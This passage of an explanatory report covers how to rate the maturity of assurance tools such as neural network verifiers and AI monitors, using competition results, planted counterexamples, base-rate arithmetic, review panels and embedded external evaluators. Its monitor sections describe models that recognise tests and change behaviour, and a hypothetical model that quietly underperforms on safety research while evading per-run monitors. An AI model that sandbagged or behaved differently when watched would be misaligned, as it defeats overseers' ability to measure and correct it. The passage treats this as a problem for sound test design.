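The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is closer to the pedestrian verifier's work. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools from 11 teams in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers group related cases into benchmarks on subjects from image classification to aircraft collision warnings.

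The person who proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which can total at most six hours. The aircraft benchmark has 186 cases with 116 seconds each, while one on text classification has 1,080 cases with 20 seconds each. These limits are much shorter than the ten minutes per scene in the pedestrian verifier's claim scope. With more time, a verifier can decide harder cases and may get some of them wrong, so giving no wrong answers at 20 seconds per case would not show that it would give none at ten minutes.

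A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets none if it reaches no verdict. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT.

A tool that returns "unsafe" must supply a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property. The organisers run the network on that input. If the output violates the property, every tool that returned "safe" for that case was wrong.

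Because of rounding, a counterexample may pass this check on one computer and narrowly fail it on another. In 2025 the organisers therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of incorrect results under each rule, including "unsafe" verdicts without a valid counterexample.

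| Verifier | Incorrect with no tolerance | Incorrect with a small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance changed 433 "safe" verdicts from correct to incorrect. Most came from SobolBox, which samples a network's inputs and proves nothing about the inputs it doesn't sample. Its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

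Some of the other verdicts may have been right. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property may hold exactly as written but fail once a tolerance loosens its limits slightly. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that returned "safe". A rater who reads that a verifier "made no errors at VNN-COMP" should therefore ask which year's rule applied.

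VNN-COMP only partly meets the conditions for an external corpus. In 2025, teams had to finalise their tools' settings before the organisers published the final cases, which limits tuning. But many benchmarks return each year, and the teams propose benchmarks and vote on which ones count in the main ranking. A tool's result on a benchmark that another team proposed and that the tool has not faced before would be much better evidence than its overall score.

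The cases are also small by industrial standards. The one closest to the pedestrian verifier uses a simplified object detector called YOLO on images only 52 pixels wide. This case is useful for finding faults, but success on it doesn't show that a verifier could handle a detector from a real car.

### When nobody knows the right answer

For most VNN-COMP cases, nobody knows in advance whether the property holds. If one tool returns "safe" and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers count the verdict as correct, even though it may be wrong.

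*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in 2023, the verifier Marabou returned "safe" for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. No participant found a counterexample, but investigators later found that the verdicts were unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

Such a mistake was hard to catch with this benchmark because its authors, wanting difficult problems, had removed nearly all the cases for which they could find a counterexample. They acknowledged in the 2025 competition report that the benchmark might not reveal unsound verifiers. In another benchmark, on classifying photographs, they deliberately kept some cases with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total.

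Voting is another way to settle unknown answers, and SV-COMP uses it to judge its validators. If at least two validators reach a decision on a witness and at least 75% of them agree, the majority's decision becomes the expected answer. This is reasonable for ranking tools, but validators that share a fault could outvote a correct one, and Beyer and Strejček warn that the resulting error counts may not be completely objective.

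Building test cases from problems with known answers is safer. One VNN-COMP benchmark starts with 100 logic puzzles, half of which have a solution. Each puzzle becomes a small network that breaks its property only if the puzzle has a solution, so the benchmark can reveal both missed violations and false alarms. These networks are very different from a pedestrian detector, though, and a verifier could handle them all correctly but still mishandle a layer type they don't contain.

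### Planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues train networks to contain a known counterexample. For each counterexample, they pick a point near the edge of the allowed inputs and train the network to answer wrongly there but correctly at every other point that an attack program tries. The boundary between right and wrong answers then runs very close to the chosen point. In one network, the average distance was 0.00026, when the allowed change to each input was 0.5.

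The counterexample has to be hard to find because most verifiers begin with a quick search for one. If that search succeeds, the verifier returns "unsafe" without starting its proof, and the case tests only the search. Zhou and colleagues therefore attacked their own networks with up to 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted across 26 networks, and those 206 went into the benchmark. The researchers also included 260 ordinary cases so a developer could not pass by assuming every case was unsafe.

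Three of the four verifiers tested missed violations. The 2023 version of Marabou returned "safe" for 29 cases with planted violations. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, an operation that slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The two verifiers shared a library that assumed the window always moved by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library calculated wrong limits without reporting an error.

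The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. A self-written suite tends to miss this kind of fault, because developers who make that assumption would probably make it in their own tests too. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have helped much either, since both had the same bug.

The verifiers failed on nearly all of this benchmark's cases for some networks and on none for others, so the 206 cases are far from independent. If we instead count the 25 networks that had a surviving counterexample, a clean run supports a failure rate below about 11% on networks of this type. The verifiers also left most planted cases undecided, so a clean run may be due more to the time limit than to sound proofs.

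Who planted the cases also matters. Some of the benchmark's creators work on α,β-CROWN, so the benchmark isn't fully external for that verifier, although they published the bug they found in it. For the pedestrian verifier, the company could ask an outside team to train several detectors with hidden failures and keep the failures' locations secret. The detectors should include every type of layer in the claim scope.

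### Leakage and test recognition

A further problem with learned monitors and other AI-based tools is that their training data may contain the test. A language model learns from huge amounts of text, which can include published test cases and their answers, and its developers may not know this has happened. The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 transparency survey in which no major AI developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data.

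For such tools, a corpus can stop being external once it is published, because models may be trained on it. The surest remedy is to write new cases after the model's training data was collected and keep them private, but then outsiders can't reproduce the test. For sensitive material, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving approved auditors private access and publishing a summary of the methods and results. Their proposal addresses safety risks, but the same arrangement would work for keeping a corpus out of training data.

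A model may also detect that it is being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found that models distinguish between tests and real use and change their behaviour to match. If the monitored model behaves well only during tests, the test will contain few violations for the monitor to catch. Testers can plant violations by instructing the model to misbehave, but a monitor that catches these may miss misbehaviour that the model tries to hide. It helps to include some cases from records of real use that people have labelled without seeing the monitor's verdicts.

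### Rare violations

Serious violations are usually rare, so a random sample of real use contains almost none. Test corpora therefore include a much larger share of them. This helps measure the share of violations a monitor catches, but it overstates the share of alarms that will be genuine in real use.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on 2% of safe runs. The testers use 1,000 runs, half of them with violations. In real use, an AI system completes a million runs a month, and one in 10,000 contains a violation.

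| | Test corpus | One month of use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 500 | 100 |
| Runs without one | 500 | 999,900 |
| Genuine alarms | 475 | 95 |
| False alarms | 10 | 19,998 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 98% | 0.5% |

The monitor performs equally well in both columns, but in real use staff would have to examine about 210 alarms to find each violation and would probably stop reading them carefully. For half the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one safe run in 10,500. A corpus with 500 safe runs is far too small to demonstrate a rate that low.

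Overall accuracy hides the problem completely. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99% of the month's runs.

A detector with a low share of genuine alarms is sometimes acceptable if a second check requires few resources. In Anthropic's search for security incidents, a first scan flagged millions of transcripts, which then went through a closer automated review. Raters should evaluate such stages together, using the share of violations expected in real use.

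### Violations outside the expected cases

A corpus can only contain violations that somebody has thought of. Some violations are also hard to see in any single run. Suppose an AI model quietly puts less effort into safety research than into other work. It might complete 150 of 1,000 coding tasks when the instructions present them as ordinary product work, but only 100 of 1,000 matched tasks when the instructions present them as safety research.

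The model fails at least 85% of the tasks under either description, so a single failure looks much like any other. Testers can see the difference only by comparing many runs of matched tasks. A monitor that checks one transcript at a time could be excellent at detecting forbidden actions but have little chance of detecting that a model isn't trying.

A rater should list the kinds of violation a monitor has been tested on and limit claims about the monitor to those kinds. The test corpus should also include some kinds of violation that the monitor's developers were not told about, and matched tasks to detect behaviour that shows up only in averages.

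### Running an external test

The outside team that assembles the corpus should divide it before the developers see any of it. The team can give the developers one part for learning the file formats and fixing crashes, and hold back the rest for the test. Dividing by detector rather than by scene is best, because if scenes from one detector appear in both parts, a fix for that detector will also improve the result on the held-back part.

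The developers then freeze the version and all its settings. If users will run the tool with its default settings, the test should too. Adjusting the settings for each group of cases, as competitors at VNN-COMP may do, shows what experts can achieve with the tool rather than what an ordinary user will get.

The outside team runs the frozen version once and reports the number of safe, unsafe and undecided verdicts for each kind of case. If the verifier misses none of 200 unsafe scenes but leaves 180 undecided, the result supports a missed-violation rate below about 1.5% under the same time limit. But the verifier decided only 20 unsafe scenes, so the rate among the scenes it decides could be as high as 14%, which matters if users will give the tool more time. The team should also list cases with unknown answers separately and not count them as successes.

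Some of the expected answers will turn out to be wrong. SV-COMP lets participants challenge them after seeing the results, and excludes any task that changes after the freeze. But developers have little reason to challenge a wrong answer that matches their tool's verdict, so someone independent should also check a random sample of the undisputed answers.

Once developers have studied a tool's failures on particular cases, those cases are no longer external for its later versions. The team should move them to the development suite, where they can still catch old bugs that return, and replace them in the external collection with new cases. If new cases are hard to produce, software can make variations of old ones. ReLUSplitter, a program used in VNN-COMP, rewrites a network so that it behaves identically but is harder to verify. The right answer stays the same and doesn't have to be worked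 out again. However, developers who have studied the original case may still recognise the property, so rewritten cases should only supplement new ones.

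## Holding the review and assigning a level

Once the results of the reproduction, the platform runs and the external tests are in, a panel has to decide which level they support. GAO recommends a five-step assessment, which should produce a credible, objective, reliable and useful result. It developed the steps with more than 180 experts, so they have broad professional support, but that support is not experimental evidence that panels following them assign more accurate levels.

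### GAO's five steps

| Step | What the panel might do for the pedestrian verifier |
|---|---|
| 1. Prepare the plan and select the team | Fix the claim scope, the date and the decision that depends on the level |
| 2. Identify the critical technologies | List the solver, the converter and every other part that could cause a missed violation |
| 3. Assess the critical technologies | Compare the evidence for each part, and for the whole tool, with the written gates |
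| 4. Prepare the report | Record the level, the evidence and any disagreement |
| 5. Use the findings | Decide whether the verifier may enter the release process, and plan the missing work |

The order matters because a panel that lists the critical parts after seeing the results can leave out the one that failed. In step 5, the main decision may be to do more work. GAO describes a technology maturation plan for immature technologies. The verifier's plan could list each gate the verifier failed, the work needed to pass and the date of the next review.

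GAO ties formal assessments to decision points where an organisation commits a lot of money. For an assurance tool, the equivalent point comes when people start to rely on its verdicts. The car company should therefore hold the review before it drops any other check because of the verifier.

The panel can check its assessment against each of GAO's four marks of a good one. A credible assessment needs people who understand both the tool and its use. For example, an expert in formal proof who has never seen a release decision might accept tests on unrealistically small networks. Objectivity matters too. GAO found that overly optimistic assumptions about maturing a technology had raised costs and caused delays in many programmes.

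An assessment is reliable if a second panel could repeat it from the same file and get the same result. GAO notes that results vary because scientists, programme managers and systems engineers each look at readiness in their own way. Written gates reduce that variation but can't eliminate it. To be useful, the assessment also has to answer the decision-makers' question in time for their decision. For example, a company about to install version 3.2 gets little help from a correct level for version 3.1.

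GAO's guide has more than 140 pages, and its three-page chapter on software describes the current state of practice. Software goes through the same five steps as hardware, because GAO's definition of a critical technology covers hardware, software and processes. The main practical difference is probably that software changes faster. A verifier can change several times during a review, so the panel should record the program's cryptographic hash at the start and confirm at the end that the version users would get has the same hash.

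### Who sits on the panel

Five people would be enough to review the pedestrian verifier. One should know how neural network verifiers work, another should be able to check the statistics, and a third should understand the computing platforms. The fourth should be an engineer who makes release decisions. The fifth, the chair, should not report to anyone whose budget depends on the result.

A technical team is most likely to leave the release engineer off the review panel. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), research with the Alan Turing Institute found that all AI audit roles require specialist knowledge of the sector, risks and regulation. For the verifier, that includes knowing what engineers do when it returns "undecided" at the end of the working day.

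The developers should present their evidence and answer questions, then leave before the panel decides. They should see the findings before publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. For example, a developer could point out that the panel had misread a log, but could not ask it to describe a missed violation as minor.

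Each panel member should write down whether the tool passes each gate before any discussion, because otherwise the first confident speaker may decide the outcome. The panel then needs to discuss only the gates on which members disagree. If the file does not show whether the tool has met a condition, the tool gets the lower level. Vasquez and colleagues use the same rule when a description falls between two adjacent levels.

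### The evidence file and dissent

| Document | Question it helps the panel answer |
|---|---|
| Claim scope and list of parts | What exactly would receive the level? |
| Gates, with the date on which the team fixed them | Did anyone move a threshold after seeing the results? |
| Complete run logs, including failed attempts | How many tries did the clean result take? |
| The outside team's report and its messages with the developers | Were the written instructions enough? |
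| Case-by-case comparison of platforms | Which verdicts changed, and from what to what? |
| History of the external corpus | Who chose the cases, and how does anyone know the answers? |
| Statement of interests | Who would gain from a higher level? |
| List of missing evidence | What did the panel request and not receive? |

The last document is easy to forget, because someone reading four hundred pages of logs will rarely notice that a page is missing. The panel should therefore start from the gates and look for the evidence each one requires. If it starts from the file, it will tend to assess whatever the developers chose to include.

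A member who disagrees with the outcome should write the dissent personally, and nobody else should edit it. A useful dissent gives the level the member would have assigned, the gate in question and the evidence that would change the member's mind. Developers can act on "I would give level 4, because all the unsafe scenes come from one city, and 100 scenes from elsewhere would settle it", but "I have concerns about robustness" is too vague to help the next panel.

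Dissents are also useful in bulk. If members of several panels object to the same gate, the fault is probably in the gate's wording.

### Self-assessment and outside review

GAO distinguishes formal assessments from "knowledge-building" self-assessments, which developers and managers carry out during a project. GAO's experts considered frequent self-assessment good practice. Some worried that teams would stop doing self-assessments because the full procedure would take too much time and money, so GAO lets them shorten the procedure.

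An advantage of self-assessment is that the developers know where the tool is weak. They are also more likely to admit it when no funding depends on the answer. On the ladder for assurance tools, self-assessment is enough for most purposes up to level 4. Level 5 is the first to require outside evidence, and it would be odd to require outsiders to run the tests but let the developers decide whether the results were good enough.

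How much an outside review can establish depends largely on what the reviewers get to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate audits of leading AI companies rather than the maturity of a technology.

| Level | Duration and access | Problems that auditors can detect | Problems that they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually weeks; queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
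| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to a model's internals, logs, safety documents and staff | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Faults in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

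Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But the two right-hand columns follow fairly directly from the auditor's access. For example, an auditor who can only query a model can't discover a second model that nobody has mentioned.

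A panel rating one verifier can borrow two practices from AAL-2 without needing a million-dollar audit. It can rerun a sample of the developers' own tests and confirm that the version under review is the one people use. Both are inexpensive for a program that runs on an ordinary server.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model, shortly before release, see too little. The cause of the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models, arose much earlier in development. Harm can also occur while a company uses a model internally, and much depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo Research does external testing, so it benefits if companies accept the argument. The argument is still sound,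 and it also applies to smaller tools. A panel that sees only the release version of a verifier can't tell how many attempts came before it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in how tests of AI models can go wrong and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

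Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may then describe the removals publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. This right is worth copying in any review, because it lets readers distinguish a report with one harmless deletion from one missing its main evidence.

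OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert their own training or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception.

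OpenAI's pilot sets limits on assessors' access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise. A review with limited access can still be useful if readers know the limits. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least find out which questions it could not answer.

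Some critics think that even employee-like access achieves little. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

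Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority, since the examiner has legal power to inspect and METR is there by invitation. But Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the terms, and their ban on vetoes answers part of the objection. People would also notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report. The social ties are harder to fix, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know one another. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships and imposing a waiting period on people who move between companies and auditors. A company choosing a readiness panel could easily apply both rules.

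### The UK debate on third-party assurance

The UK government and a House of Commons committee have prioritised different obstacles. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market but considered the quality of their services unclear. None of the existing certifications came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The department considered certifying people, certifying audit processes and accrediting firms. It preferred to start with people because technical standards for AI audits were still new, and certifying a process too early might suggest a consensus that did not exist.

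The roadmap also identified access to information as a problem and included a plan to explore best practices for it. It did not propose compulsory assessments. In April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, was asked about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied that nearly all AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

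The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) is more critical. It lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models. The committee praises the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, but points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release.

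The committee has the stronger case for the most capable models, since regulation at the point of use comes too late to prevent harm during a developer's internal use. The department's concern about quality still applies, because a legal right of access achieves little if reviewers don't know what to look for. For an ordinary verifier, a customer can often secure access by contract, refusing to buy the tool until a panel has seen the complete logs.

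### RAIL, an automated panel

RAIL, the classifier Vasquez and colleagues built for their Unified AI Readiness Level, applies several of these ideas with language models instead of people. It assigns a project a level from 1 to 9 based on a written description.

Seven raters first work without seeing one another's answers. One looks for the most advanced setting in which the technology has demonstrably worked and proposes a level, e. Each of the other six considers one of the scale's six areas, such as data quality, and caps the level at 9, 6 or 4. A cap of 9 means no restriction, and a rater who sets a lower cap must quote the passage that reveals the problem.

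Ordinary program code, with no language model involved, then calculates

L = min(e, c1, c2, c3, c4, c5, c6, r)

where c1 to c6 are the caps. The last term, r, is 7 if the technology belongs to a regulated field and the description mentions no certification, and 9 otherwise. Finally, another language model acts as chief. It reads all the answers and proposes a level, v, and the final result is min(v, L). The chief can therefore lower the panel's result but never raise it.

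One thesis in the test set described an image model running on a public cloud service. The first rater treated this as real-world operation and proposed level 7, which Vasquez and colleagues themselves call debatable. A cap lowered the result to 4. The chief accepted this but recorded that the deployment suggested a higher level.

RAIL sets the level at the lowest cap, so a persuasive argument for one part of the work can't make up for a weakness in another. In a single overall judgement, an impressive experiment could outweigh an unresolved legal problem. The drawback of RAIL's rule is that one mistaken cap can hold the level down, and the chief can't correct it. A human panel that adopts the rule should let the chair send a doubtful finding back to the member who made it, with a written reason, but should not let the chair raise the level alone.

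### The test on ten theses

Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican research centre. They compared RAIL with a single prompt for each of three scales, using the same language model throughout.

| Scale | Method | Mean level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TRL | One prompt | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| AI-adapted TRL (AI Watch) | One prompt | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level | One prompt | 4.7 | 3–5 |
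| Unified AI Readiness Level | RAIL | 4.5 | 3–5 |

With the AI-adapted scale, the model rated six of the ten theses at level 7, which requires a prototype in real operation. That is hard to believe of student projects. It gave level 7 to one method that had reconstructed a single object with a real camera, even though its assessment included the caveat that a test on one object left the method's generality uncertain.

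Most of the drop from 6.2 to 4.5 comes from the unified scale's stricter rules, since a single prompt with that scale already brought the mean down to 4.7. The panel lowered two more theses from 5 to 4. In one of them, on detecting tomatoes, the data quality rater found a statement that the validation images were unevenly divided between classes, which the single prompt had missed. Catching such details is a plausible benefit of giving each rater one narrow task, but the evidence comes from very few cases.

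Averages on an ordinal scale also hide differences between individual ratings. The plain TRL and RAIL averages differ by only 0.2, but the two methods gave the same level to just five of the ten theses. RAIL was lower on three and higher on two.

No experts had rated the theses, so nobody knows which of the levels were right. The experiment shows that RAIL gives lower levels than the AI-adapted scale, but not that they are more accurate. A program that always answered "4" would also have avoided inflated ratings. The test also provides no evidence that the chief is useful, because the chief never lowered a result in the cases that Vasquez and colleagues audited.

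Vasquez and colleagues report that an earlier assistant for plain TRLs matched experts exactly on four of eight prototypes and came within one level on three more. One level can separate a laboratory test from a test by outsiders, so neither system should assign a level alone. RAIL takes about two minutes per document and would be reasonable to use for a first reading, since its quotations direct the panel to problems the developers have admitted somewhere in the file.

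### When evidence is missing

RAIL and an evidence gate treat missing evidence in opposite ways. RAIL's raters return a cap of 9 for any area the description omits, as the unified scale requires. The cap is also 9 if a rater's answer is too garbled for the program to read. At an evidence gate, the tool fails if a document is missing or a test never ran.

RAIL's rule makes sense for its purpose. The author of a thesis may have had no reason to discuss data rights, and a classifier can't ask the author about them. Without the rule, language models also tend to invent problems in areas that a text doesn't cover. RAIL is still strict elsewhere, since its first rater gives credit only for work that the description reports as done.

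By contrast, a panel deciding whether people may rely on a tool can request the missing document, and the developers know in advance what the gate requires. If they still don't supply it, they most likely never did the test or didn't like the result, and neither supports a higher level. A panel that uses RAIL for a first read should therefore treat a cap of 9 as "no problem mentioned" and never as a pass.

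### A constructed case

In an invented case, developers ask a panel to give their neural network verifier level 5 for two platforms, a reference platform and a second one with a different processor. The verifier has already reached level 4. An outside team assembled 1,200 cases that the developers had never seen, and 210 of them contain planted violations. Each violation has a counterexample, which the team confirmed by running the network on both platforms.

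On the reference platform, the verifier returns "unsafe" for all 210 planted violations and "safe" for 630 other cases, and it leaves 360 undecided. The team wrote the gates before the runs.

| Condition for level 5 | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An outside team gets the same verdicts on the reference platform | 1,200 of 1,200 match | Pass |
| No missed violation among at least 200 planted ones | 0 missed out of 210 | Pass |
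| The verifier decides at least 65% of cases | 840 of 1,200, or 70% | Pass |
| No case is safe on one claimed platform and unsafe on another | Two such cases | Fail |

The developers' draft summary puts the missed-violation rate below 0.36%, with 95% confidence. They got this figure by entering all 840 decided cases into the zero-failure formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/840). But only the 210 unsafe cases count as trials, so the correct bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/210), or about 1.4%. That bound holds only if the 210 cases are independent, so the panel should ask how many different networks they come from.

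The second platform gives the same verdict as the reference platform on 1,194 of the 1,200 cases (99.5%). Four of the six differences are changes from "safe" to "undecided". In the other two, the verifier returns "safe" for networks with confirmed counterexamples.

The two wrong verdicts are worse than 50 changes from "safe" to "undecided" would have been, but the agreement rate, which the developers call excellent at 99.5%, counts every disagreement equally. If those 50 changes had been the only ones, agreement would have fallen to 95.8%, but the verifier would have passed because it would still have decided 66% of the cases and misled nobody.

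The percentage also has the wrong denominator. The second platform missed two of 210 violations, or about 1%, and the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3%. It would also have failed the external corpus condition, which allowed no misses.

The broad claim stays at level 4 because it covers both platforms, and level 5 requires agreement on every claimed platform. Good results on one can't compensate for wrong verdicts on the other. The developers may withdraw the second platform from the claim and ask for level 5 on the reference platform alone. The panel members disagree about this narrower claim.

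Three members would grant level 5 now. The narrower claim meets every written condition, and the 1.4% bound comes from counting results, so it holds for cases of this kind whatever went wrong elsewhere. Refusing would also penalise the developers for running an extra test, since a competitor that had never tried a second platform would have received level 5 with the same evidence.

The other two want to know the cause first. If the fault is in a library that only the second platform uses, the reference platform is unaffected. But the verifier may be ignoring rounding errors on both platforms, and the reference platform may have happened to round in the right direction on these two cases. Its clean result would then be partly luck, and users with slightly different networks might get wrong verdicts. The developers could check this by rerunning the two cases on the reference platform with the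 additions in a different order. If the verdict changes to "safe", the fault is in the shared code.

It is probably better to grant level 5 to the reference platform now and require an explanation of the two errors before granting level 6. A level 5 tool is not yet part of anyone's workflow, so a delay in finding the cause puts few people at risk. The argument for waiting is much stronger if the customer treats level 5 as permission to rely on the tool, or if the rerun would take only an afternoon. A chair with the same one-way authority as RAIL's chief could also hold the level at 4 and give a written reason.

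The two dissenting members record that they would have assigned level 4 and that the rerun would settle the disagreement. If the rerun shows a fault in the shared code, the panel withdraws the level 5 rating. The repaired verifier then starts again at level 4, with new planted violations.

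## Reporting a level without overstating it

A panel may spend weeks on a review, but most people will see only a number in a brochure or a funding proposal. If the panel in the constructed case published only "level 5", a customer who uses the second platform would reasonably assume that the rating covered that platform.

### A form for a published rating

This form records the outcome of that invented review.

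| Entry | What the panel writes |
|---|---|
| Level and scale | 5, on the ladder for assurance tools |
| Claim scope | Image classifiers like those in the outside team's corpus; default settings; reference platform only |
| Version | 2.4, with the program's hash |
| Date | 1 December 2026; review again by 1 June 2027 |
| Assessor | Panel of five, paid by the developers; three members voted for level 5 and two for level 4 |
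| Gates passed | An outside rerun matched on all 1,200 cases; no missed violation among 210; 70% of cases decided |
| Gates failed | Second platform: a verdict of safe on two networks with confirmed counterexamples |
| Gates untested | Full-scale problems in a user's workflow; pilot; qualification |
| What would lower the level | A wrong verdict on either network after reordering the additions; a missed violation in use; a new solver |

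The failed gate belongs on the form even though the developers withdrew the second platform from their claim. If it were left off, the next customer might install the verifier on that platform and never learn about the two wrong verdicts. Failed and untested gates need separate entries because only a failed gate is evidence of a fault.

Readers also need to know which evidence outsiders can examine. Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers who publish safety claims about powerful AI models to include a claim inventory. The inventory would give each claim's scope, the material needed to check it, who may see that material, and any uncertainty caused by limited access or later changes to the model. If even confidential review is impossible, the researchers could still mention the result as context but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. A readiness panel could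 apply the same rule. For example, if a customer lets nobody else see a pilot's records, the pilot should not support a published level 7.

### Correcting an inflated statement

Suppose the developers' brochure contains this paragraph:

> Our verifier has reached TRL 7. It runs on two platforms with 99.5% agreement, misses fewer than 0.4% of violations, and uses a solver that has been in industrial use for ten years. A car maker will pilot it in March. Detectors that pass are safe to deploy.

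The evidence supports this version:

> On the reference platform, version 2.4 of our verifier is at level 5 on the assurance-tool ladder. It missed none of 210 violations planted by an outside team, which suggests a miss rate below about 1.4% if the cases are independent. It left 30% of all cases undecided. On a second platform it passed two unsafe networks, so we do not recommend using it there. A car maker plans to pilot it in March.

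The corrected version still mentions the pilot but no longer uses it to justify a higher level. It omits the solver's ten years of service because the solver was used for something else during that time. It also drops the brochure's last sentence, since a verdict of "safe" covers only the property that the verifier checked. It specifies which computer a customer should run the verifier on.

### Common overstatements

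| Overstatement | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Planned work counted as done | "Will", "expects to" or "on track for" beside a level | The date of the test and its log |
| One demonstration called operation | A single site, a best case or an "up to" figure | The number of uses and the typical result |
| A borrowed component's maturity claimed | The evidence concerns the component's earlier use | Tests of the component in the new system |
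| Levels averaged | A decimal, or a level above that of the weakest part | The level of each essential part |
| A high level read as proof of safety | "TRL 9, therefore safe" | The error rates and the property checked |
| An old rating kept after a change | No version or date | A list of changes since the review |

*Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) tested sixteen language-processing tools, including the popular library spaCy, on aircraft maintenance records. Their accuracy was so low that the researchers rated all of them at level 1 or 2 for this purpose. Those ratings are arguably too low, because the researchers also marked tools down for poor documentation and awkward installation. But the accuracy scores alone are a good reason not to copy a tool's level from one field to another.

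Popovich (2025), in *The TRA Tool*, describes a system with parts at levels 9, 9, 7, 6 and 5. The average of 7.2 suggests a prototype in real operation, although one part has only reached level 5. Popovich, a spacecraft engineer, also warns that developers can claim progress by counting an earlier version, or experience with something similar, as the prototype.

People often confuse maturity with quality, so careful raters warn against it. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (2026) reviews AI for a treatment that uses electrodes in the brain. Two reviewers rated each study separately and chose the lower level when published details were insufficient. They state that the levels are independent of scientific quality. On their scale, adoption by several medical centres can be enough for level 9, but adoption alone doesn't show that patients do better.

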